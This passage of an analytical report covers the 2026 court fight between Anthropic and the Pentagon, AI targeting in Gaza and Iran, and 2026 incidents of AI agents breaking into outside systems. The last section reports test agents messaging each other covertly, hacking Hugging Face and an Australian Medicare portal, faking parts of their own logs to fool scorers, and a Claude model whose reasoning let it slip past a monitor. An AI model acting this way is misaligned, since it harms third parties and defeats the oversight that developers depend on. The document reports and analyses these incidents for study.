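The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

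Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. But they always banned mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning the use of weapons that fire without human involvement.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

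Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 pm on the 27th to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either designate the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated Claude as both too dangerous to use and too important to do without. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th.

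About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company a risk under both laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose four-page memo justified the decision, emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and said he thought they were "very close".

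### Why the two courts disagreed

One designation was based on section 3252 of the military procurement code. Anthropic challenged it before Judge Lin in California, together with the orders from Trump and Hegseth. The other designation was based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Companies challenge designations under that law directly in the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*.

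| | Judge Lin, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice before the decision | Required | Not required, because of urgency |
| Result | Struck down | Upheld, 2 to 1 |

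The disagreement comes partly from the wording of the laws. Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. Lin held that this means covert acts, not an open argument over contract terms. The 2018 Act also covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as the government needs.

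Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, held that manipulation requires no bad motive. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's account of the opinion, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

The courts disagree about the Pentagon's motive. Lin found that it had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She relied partly on Michael's memo, in which he wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The majority agreed that the company's advocacy was protected speech but found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract.

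Lin was also judging Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott, which look much more like punishment than Claude's exclusion from military systems does. Her reading still fits the evidence better. Government lawyers told her that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said, and she concluded from this that signing would not have saved the company.

The judges also differed over the technical danger. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not contest this. The government's lawyers instead cited the risk that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each version and decides when to install it. The majority found this insufficient because Anthropic shapes every new version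 through training and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

The majority is right that a military cannot refuse updates for long. But this danger applies to any AI supplier, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude is no riskier than other "black box" models. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the government's lawyers also told her contractors could still use Claude to write software for national security systems under the section 3252 designation, which is hard to reconcile with the concern that Claude might be poisoned.

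Lin found that the Pentagon had skipped its own safeguards too. Under its rules, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, did it instead. Hegseth declared that no milder measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one.

The D.C. Circuit was more forgiving under the 2018 Act. It accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" rather than examine every use of Claude. It also held that any failure to give notice was harmless because he had considered Anthropic's objections afterwards and rejected them in June. The holding on notice is not very convincing, since Hegseth had announced in February that his decision was final.

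Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" should mean deliberate, deceptive subversion, because the law lists it with "sabotage" and malicious functions. She said the law was not aimed at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words supported a different reading. Henderson also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

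Deference probably mattered as well. In April the same three judges had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during a military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Lin also accepted that judges owe the government deference on national security, but she wanted evidence of a specific threat and found none.

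Neither case is over. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its challenge, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. Supporters of the request include the former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

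As of 20 November, the full court had not answered the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected it to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence, since the full court turns down most such requests. The government was expected to appeal against Lin's judgment, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. For now, civilian agencies may use Claude, but the Pentagon may not, and its contractors may not use it for defence work.

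### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The Pentagon's main argument is about democratic control of the military. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces within limits set by Congress, and nobody elected Dario Amodei. If every supplier could add its own limits, the rules for using force would depend on which company had won the contract. Someone who supports Anthropic's two bans might object if another supplier forbade using its model to defend Taiwan. The appeals court majority made a version of this point, saying that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

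Michael also complained that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms. But if Michael's account is accurate, a commander whose base was under drone attack might have had to phone a company in San Francisco, and no military could sensibly agree to that.

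The Pentagon also argued that a restricted model might fail during an operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Claude had already refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem.

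But Claude refused because of its training, not a contract. Deleting two bans from a contract would not change how the model behaves or rule out unexpected refusals. The risk of failure is a good reason to test models hard and to ask for versions trained for military work, but not to insist on "any lawful use" wording.

Anthropic defended its two bans with different arguments. To defend the ban on autonomous weapons, Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that mistakes could be grave. This is a developer's claim about its own product, and a better model could make it obsolete. The Pentagon could reply that it has its own rules for autonomous weapons and can run its own tests.

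On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, US agencies have bought phone location records from commercial brokers without a warrant. A team of analysts could use such records to follow a few hundred people, but an AI system could combine them with other data to describe the friendships, religion and politics of millions. Each step might be legal, in which case a promise to stay within the law would not prevent it.

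Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". That would be closer to misalignment than to misuse, because nobody would have asked for the extra data.

Anthropic has a better claim to be heard on reliability than on surveillance, since it knows its models better than the Pentagon does. Congress should decide how much surveillance Americans live under, even if it has been slow to do so. A company that sees this gap in the law is still entitled not to sell its product for uses that fall within it.

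Both sides agree that the Pentagon may buy from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which sided with the Pentagon, accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business", but argues that a supplier the military depends on cannot reserve control over lawful uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). The courts had to decide whether the government could go beyond ending the contract and label the company a security risk.

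### What a supplier can see on a classified network

Anthropic could not have caught the Pentagon breaking its terms. Its safeguards on the commercial version of Claude detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. The government version, Claude Gov, has a more limited monitor that gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The company also cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model after delivery. Lin's order describes the usage terms as "a purely contractual limit".

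Anthropic made the same point to the D.C. Circuit, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). This was the company's best evidence that it could not sabotage an operation, but it suggested just as strongly that the company could not oversee one.

Suppose analysts on a classified network use Claude to match purchased location records with the names of two million people who attended protests. This would almost certainly breach Anthropic's terms. The company would find out only if someone told it or a journalist reported the breach. It could then sue or refuse to supply the next version, but the installed model would keep running.

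The ban would still have some effect inside the Pentagon. A military lawyer could tell a commander that the project broke the contract, and a whistleblower could cite the clause. Under a contract that allows "any lawful use", the lawyer can ask only whether the project is legal, which the government's own lawyers will usually decide in secret.

Training is the one restraint that a supplier can deliver with the model. If Anthropic trained Claude to refuse to profile protesters, Claude would probably refuse on a classified network too. Users could get around this by splitting the project into small tasks that each look harmless. The bigger obstacle is now legal, because the D.C. Circuit majority treated Anthropic's shaping of Claude through training as a form of manipulation. On that reasoning, a supplier is more of a security risk if its restrictions work than if they exist only on paper.

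Of the overseers discussed so far, the supplier knows the most about the model but is among those who see the least of how people use it. It also wants the next contract, and a company that depends on the Pentagon for much of its income has a strong reason not to ask what its model is doing.

### What rival suppliers accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised the same concerns and "would never hold any veto power". Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal* that OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government banned Anthropic.

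In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". He was describing a competitor on the day his own company lost the business, so his verdict deserves somewhat less weight. Lin quoted the memo but had no reason to examine OpenAI's contract, and did not decide whether Amodei was right.

Hegseth's January order gives a better idea of what rivals can have obtained. If officials follow it, every new AI contract will contain "any lawful use" wording, so a supplier cannot keep an enforceable ban on something the law allows. The supplier can still train its model to refuse certain tasks, or have the contract repeat existing legal limits. Repeating those limits may let the supplier end the contract if the Pentagon breaks them. But it would not stop the protest project if government lawyers considered the project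 legal, and the supplier would still need a way to find out about the project.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, who wrote in a personal capacity. If enough engineers refuse to work on military models, a supplier may have to listen to them, though they know even less than their employers do about what happens on a classified network.

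### When the customer withdraws its consent

Anthropic's bans lasted about two years because the Pentagon wanted Claude and was willing to accept them. When Hegseth changed his mind, the bans only meant that the Pentagon would need another company's model for either kind of use, and other companies were willing to sell.

Refusing also cost far more than one contract. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that if the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Anthropic could afford to fight in two courts, but a start-up with one large defence contract would probably sign whatever the Pentagon sent. The June 2026 White House memorandum on national security AI adds to the pressure by directing agencies to drop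 suppliers that repeatedly resist its policies.

Anthropic kept some leverage because its models were good. In April, a month after the designations, it announced Mythos, a model it offered for defensive cybersecurity, and discussed collaborating on it with senior White House officials. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. This leverage lasts only until a rival catches up, and it doesn't depend on whether a company's terms are wise.

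Because Anthropic sued, the government had to file its reasons in court, and the public can now read Michael's memo, months of negotiating emails and a description of how the Pentagon tests Claude. An ordinary contract negotiation would have revealed almost none of this. But the documents mainly cover the contract terms and the dispute over them, and contain very little about how the military used Claude.

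The monitor on Claude Gov, which already scores prompts for risk, could help with that. The Pentagon's inspector general could review the highest-scoring prompts without anyone at Anthropic seeing them. This review would catch an analyst who openly asked for a list of protesters. It would be less likely to catch a surveillance programme made up of thousands of routine database questions, so reviewers would also need to look at each user's prompts over several months.

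## Military targeting and weapons: testing and review from within

The US military's AI is subject to several internal checks. Lawyers and senior officials review a new weapon long before any review by the Pentagon's inspector general, and another check takes place only after a strike has killed civilians. No AI regulator takes part, because the EU's AI Act excludes military systems and the White House's civilian rules exclude American weapons.

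| Check | Who performs it | When | Are the results public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Military and Pentagon lawyers | Before the military buys or deploys a weapon | Rarely |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Three top Pentagon officials | Before development and again before deployment | No |
| Operational testing | The services' testers, under a central testing office | Before full production | Partly, in an annual report |
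| Inspector general | The Pentagon's own auditors and investigators | At any stage | Often, unless classified |
| Investigation of civilian harm | Officers the military appoints | After a strike | Only if the military chooses |

### Legal review and the directive on autonomous weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty applies while the state is studying, developing, buying or adopting the weapon. Each state reviews its own weapons, and the article does not require it to publish anything. The United States and Israel have not joined the treaty, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of its weapons since 1974.

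Lawyers reviewing a weapon consider how the military will normally use it. They would reject a shell designed to wound with fragments that X-rays cannot detect, because a treaty bans it. They would probably approve an accurate cruise missile, because a crew can aim it at a barracks without hitting the houses nearby. It is less clear whether software that suggests the barracks as a target counts as a weapon or means of warfare. A state could therefore review the missile but not the software used to choose its target. Software also changes after the review, and Article 36 does not specify how big an update must be to require another one.

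The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the military must test the weapon under realistic conditions. The directive does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve every shot.

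Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials. The under secretaries for policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review a weapon before formal development. They review it again before deployment, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as a ship's guns that shoot down incoming missiles while a sailor supervises. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review if the military urgently needs the weapon. Congress now requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon does not publish the reviews.

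Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The disagreement matters because a weapon that attacks only targets a person has selected skips the senior review, so officials who want a weapon quickly have a reason to describe it that way.

The directive also does little to control the military's most important targeting software, Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence to suggest targets. A person approves the target and a separate weapon hits it, so the senior review would not normally apply.

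### What the 2025 cuts left

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to evaluate their own weapons. The services run the trials, using ordinary troops in realistic conditions, while the office approves the plans and assesses the results. A major weapons programme cannot enter full production until the office has reported on it. The office also sends Congress an annual report and publishes an unclassified version.

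In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said the office was doing redundant work and expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. The office kept its legal duties, which cover more than 200 programmes, or at least four for each remaining employee. The director can report problems to Congress, but the secretary decides how many staff the director has to look for them.

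Targeting software needs more testing than a gun does. Testers have to try it with camouflage, bad weather and unfamiliar buildings, and repeat the tests after each large update. They also have to test the officers who will use it, since a tool that is right 90% of the time is dangerous if people trust it completely.

The Pentagon is expanding the organisations that buy and use autonomous weapons. In mid-2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). He later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months after that an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The new organisations may deliver weapons faster, but they will give testers more to do.

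The Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response plan, launched in 2022, fared worse than the testing office. It called for planners to map where civilians were in real time and analyse the risks to them before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the following year, although some of them may have been defending their own work.

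*Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reported that Central Command, which ran the war in Iran, cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one. The Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). Finding out whether AI makes strikes safer would require comparing many strikes that used it with many that did not, which is hard without good records of who died.

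The U.S. military still counts some of the people it kills. It acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, a figure that excludes deaths from its airstrikes on boats in the Caribbean and Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026).

The office of the Pentagon's inspector general survived, but President Trump dismissed the person who held the post, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general, in January 2025. The defence secretary can stop an audit that needs access to operational plans or intelligence if he considers this necessary for national security, though Congress must be told why. The chair of the Federal Reserve has a similar power over audits of monetary policy. The inspector general's 2022 evaluation of Project Maven, the programme behind the targeting software, examined how officials managed the contracts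 but did not measure how often the software was wrong.

### Lavender

The best-known allegations about AI targeting concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to select people for bombing. Six intelligence officers told him that it scored Gaza's residents by how closely they resembled known militants, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people.

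Officers checked a sample of several hundred names and found Lavender about 90% accurate. After that, according to Abraham's sources, an officer often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

If the 10% error rate held for the whole list of 37,000 people, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of them. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could have approved the whole list in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. Checking the target's sex would identify a woman listed by mistake, but not a civilian man who had been given a militant's old phone.

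The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and called such systems "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". It said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition.

In both accounts, software supplies information about a possible target and a person makes the decision. They differ on how much checking that person did. Records of how long officers spent on each name and which files they opened would do much to settle this, but no published inquiry has produced them.

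### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Independent investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Iranian state media reported 168.

The US military was using AI heavily that day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that the military relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. The Decoder reported that Maven included Anthropic's Claude, the model in the contract dispute, and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in the campaign, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*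 (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus.

The military had once classified the school building as an Iranian naval facility. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that the site had gained separate entrances by early 2016 and had an outdoor play area visible on Google Earth by 2017. An intelligence analyst flagged the changes in 2019. But the note went unseen and the military's systems did not share information properly, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarised.

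#### The investigation

The military quickly began reviewing the strike and within about a week had evidence that outdated intelligence was partly to blame, according to Egypt Independent. It then opened a formal investigation. An American official expected this to take months and to include interviews with everyone from the strike's planners to those who carried it out, Michigan Public reported.

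The investigators gave Central Command their findings in April. On 19 May its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In July members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

In October Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which summarised a Bloomberg story. In early December it still seemed to be unpublished.

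An official had said the report was delayed because the failures went back years and needed further examination. That may explain part of the delay, but it does not explain why the report had to wait for an election, and Bloomberg's sources said it had been nearly finished for months. After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 and killed at least 42 people, the military published a redacted investigation within seven months.

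The Pentagon has therefore published no findings about AI's part in the Minab strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites unnamed sources who blamed people. The reported findings about the old classification and the missed note support their account. Still, human error at the start does not rule out a contribution from AI later. If Maven processed this target, as it did almost all the others, it either repeated the wrong classification or failed to flag the conflicting evidence.

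More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth in March to ask how much the military had relied on AI in its strikes on Iran. Amnesty International wants investigators to examine how AI may have been used at each step, from gathering intelligence to taking precautions, and to publish the results. The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary points out that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause an AI system, bring in an independent auditor or account publicly for a disaster on this scale.

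Outsiders have established as much as they can without the military's records. In September a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime through an indiscriminate attack. The White House and State Department rejected the report. The mission had written to Washington three times without a reply, so it could establish where the missile was aimed but not how the building got on the target list.

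### Why an approval record can hide the AI

A targeting tool can influence a strike long before anyone approves it, because it determines which sites an officer sees, their order and their descriptions. If the military saves only the officer's approval of a site, an investigator will find a location, a type of target, a time and the officer's name. Those entries could look identical after any of the following sequences, all of which are possible in the Minab case.

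| What may have happened | What an investigator would need |
|---|---|
| A planner took the building from an old list, and Maven only displayed it | The old list and a log of the planner's choices |
| Maven ranked the building highly because a database called it a naval facility | The ranking and the data behind it |
| Maven had recent images of the school but did not flag the conflict | Those images and the same version of the software, to run it again |

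In an earlier case, the public did not learn for seven years that AI had been involved. In 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press.

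The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Before then, anyone investigating the attack without access to secret records would have seen a commander's decision and had no reason to ask about software. The number of American strikes that Maven has aided is still classified.

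Approval records are also a poor measure of how carefully people check the software. Suppose a tool suggests 1,000 targets, 100 of which are wrong, and officers reject 25 of the wrong ones and approve everything else. They will have approved 975 targets, including 75 wrong ones. The same 97.5% approval rate could occur if the tool were excellent and the officers found little to reject. A tester could tell the difference by adding known mistakes to a training exercise and counting how many the officers catch.

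Giving officers more time for each approval helps only if they use it to look at new information. In Minab, a few minutes checking recent satellite images might have saved the school, but an officer would have learned nothing by rereading the old database entry.

### Responsibility and the case for fewer errors

Armed forces reply that a person remains responsible for every strike. Directive 3000.09 requires people who authorise or operate autonomous weapons to do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, also holds the Pentagon responsible. This is the right starting point, because an officer should not be able to avoid responsibility by blaming an AI system.

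The law of war judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. A commander who saw the words "naval facility" and had no reason to doubt them may have acted lawfully, even though many other people could have corrected the entry over ten years. But Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that using outdated intelligence was itself a failure to take all feasible precautions. Deciding whether that is true requires examining the database and the software as well as the commander's actions.

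The military's other argument is that AI could prevent mistakes. People make terrible targeting errors without it; the Kunduz attack, for example, happened before Project Maven existed. A tool that compared thousands of old target entries with new satellite images might have detected a playground at a supposed naval base. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, but gives few details.

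The public evidence for this argument is weak so far. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reports that the military has confirmed its AI tools "help us sift through vast amounts of data in seconds", but this describes only their speed. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are probably out of date because AI has improved greatly since then, but the Pentagon would have to publish new ones to confirm that.

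Shabibi looked at Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. Harm increased, but this does not show that AI caused it, because the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes there earlier that year. A fair comparison would require knowing which strikes used Maven.

A more accurate targeting tool could still lead to more deaths, because it also lets a military attack more targets. If AI halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong place but triples the number of strikes, the number of wrong strikes rises by 50%.

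Central Command's new verification tools also need testing. If they take their descriptions of buildings from the same old database, they may confirm its mistakes. The testing office could check this by giving the tools the information the military held about Minab on 27 February and seeing whether they flag the school.

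## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about detection

Most of the failures described so far were errors or misuse. The best evidence on detecting misalignment comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during training or testing. Both companies had detailed records of the agents' actions, engineers who could interpret them, and the freedom to publish, but they still missed some incidents for weeks or months.

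### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents looking for a way to cheat discovered that they could leave each other messages, and about 1,200 did. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find out how the test was scored. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

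Hugging Face announced a security breach on 16 July. OpenAI later explained in a technical report that it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. The next day, staff found that OpenAI's agents had collected some of the login details that Hugging Face knew an attacker had taken. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

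OpenAI had earlier records and alarms, but nobody connected them until after Hugging Face had gone public. Agents began leaving each other messages in mid-May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity later that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the messages, but the people on call decided that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken control of a shared piece of software. They fixed the flaws they had found, and testing resumed on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for handling incidents knew how significant the messages were.

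METR's investigation began at the end of July. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and reasoning. Most transcripts were far too long to read in full, so the investigators had other AI agents do much of the analysis. The agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that some of them had lied.

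OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine, supplied the records and could remove non-public information from METR's report. It also answered questions freely and provided far more transcripts when METR pointed out gaps. METR substantially revised its findings as a result, so an investigator who stopped after the first visit would have published a worse account.

METR found that agents had faked part of the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received. The fakes METR found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents seemed to be trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. But METR could have missed subtler fakes, and a reviewer cannot fully trust a log that the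 system under review can change.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet.

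Anthropic had found the three incidents by using AI to scan about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan mistakenly left out a group of transcripts. Staff discovered the omission in August while collecting material for METR. The missing group contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to the assessment it published in September. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 77 working years. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

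The company also corrected its first explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude kept describing its surroundings as simulated. By September it had concluded that the models disregarded good evidence that the internet was real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Researchers re-ran Claude Mythos 5, the model in the worst incident, from various points in its transcript, adding stronger hints that real systems were involved. It generally continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

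A reviewer who relies on an AI system's explanation of its own conduct can be misled, and so can another AI system. Anthropic tested a new type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at risk. Other safeguards would have blocked the attack, including the filters Anthropic normally ships with its models.

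Outside testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found another case. On 4 August they reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges this.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent retrieved some non-public data, but Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said nobody believed it had reached personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

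Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from official emails and text messages. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address for public tip-offs, and staff saw the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. Nothing in this timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed the breach itself.

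OpenAI reported the breach by email 83 days after it happened, having taken up to 54 days to find it and at least another 29 to report it. Better monitoring could have shortened only the time to detection. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). The detailed timeline became public because a senator asked for the correspondence and a minister released almost 100 pages to parliament.

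| | Hugging Face attack | Anthropic's four incidents | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Records used | Security alerts and matching login details | Transcripts of tests | Past training and testing runs |
| Time before the developer knew | Nine days from the start of the attack | About seven months for the oldest | Up to 54 days |
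| Who made it public | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic | The Australian government |

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 incidents, most of them from May or June, and had taken months to discover or disclose them, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

### What a sample can find

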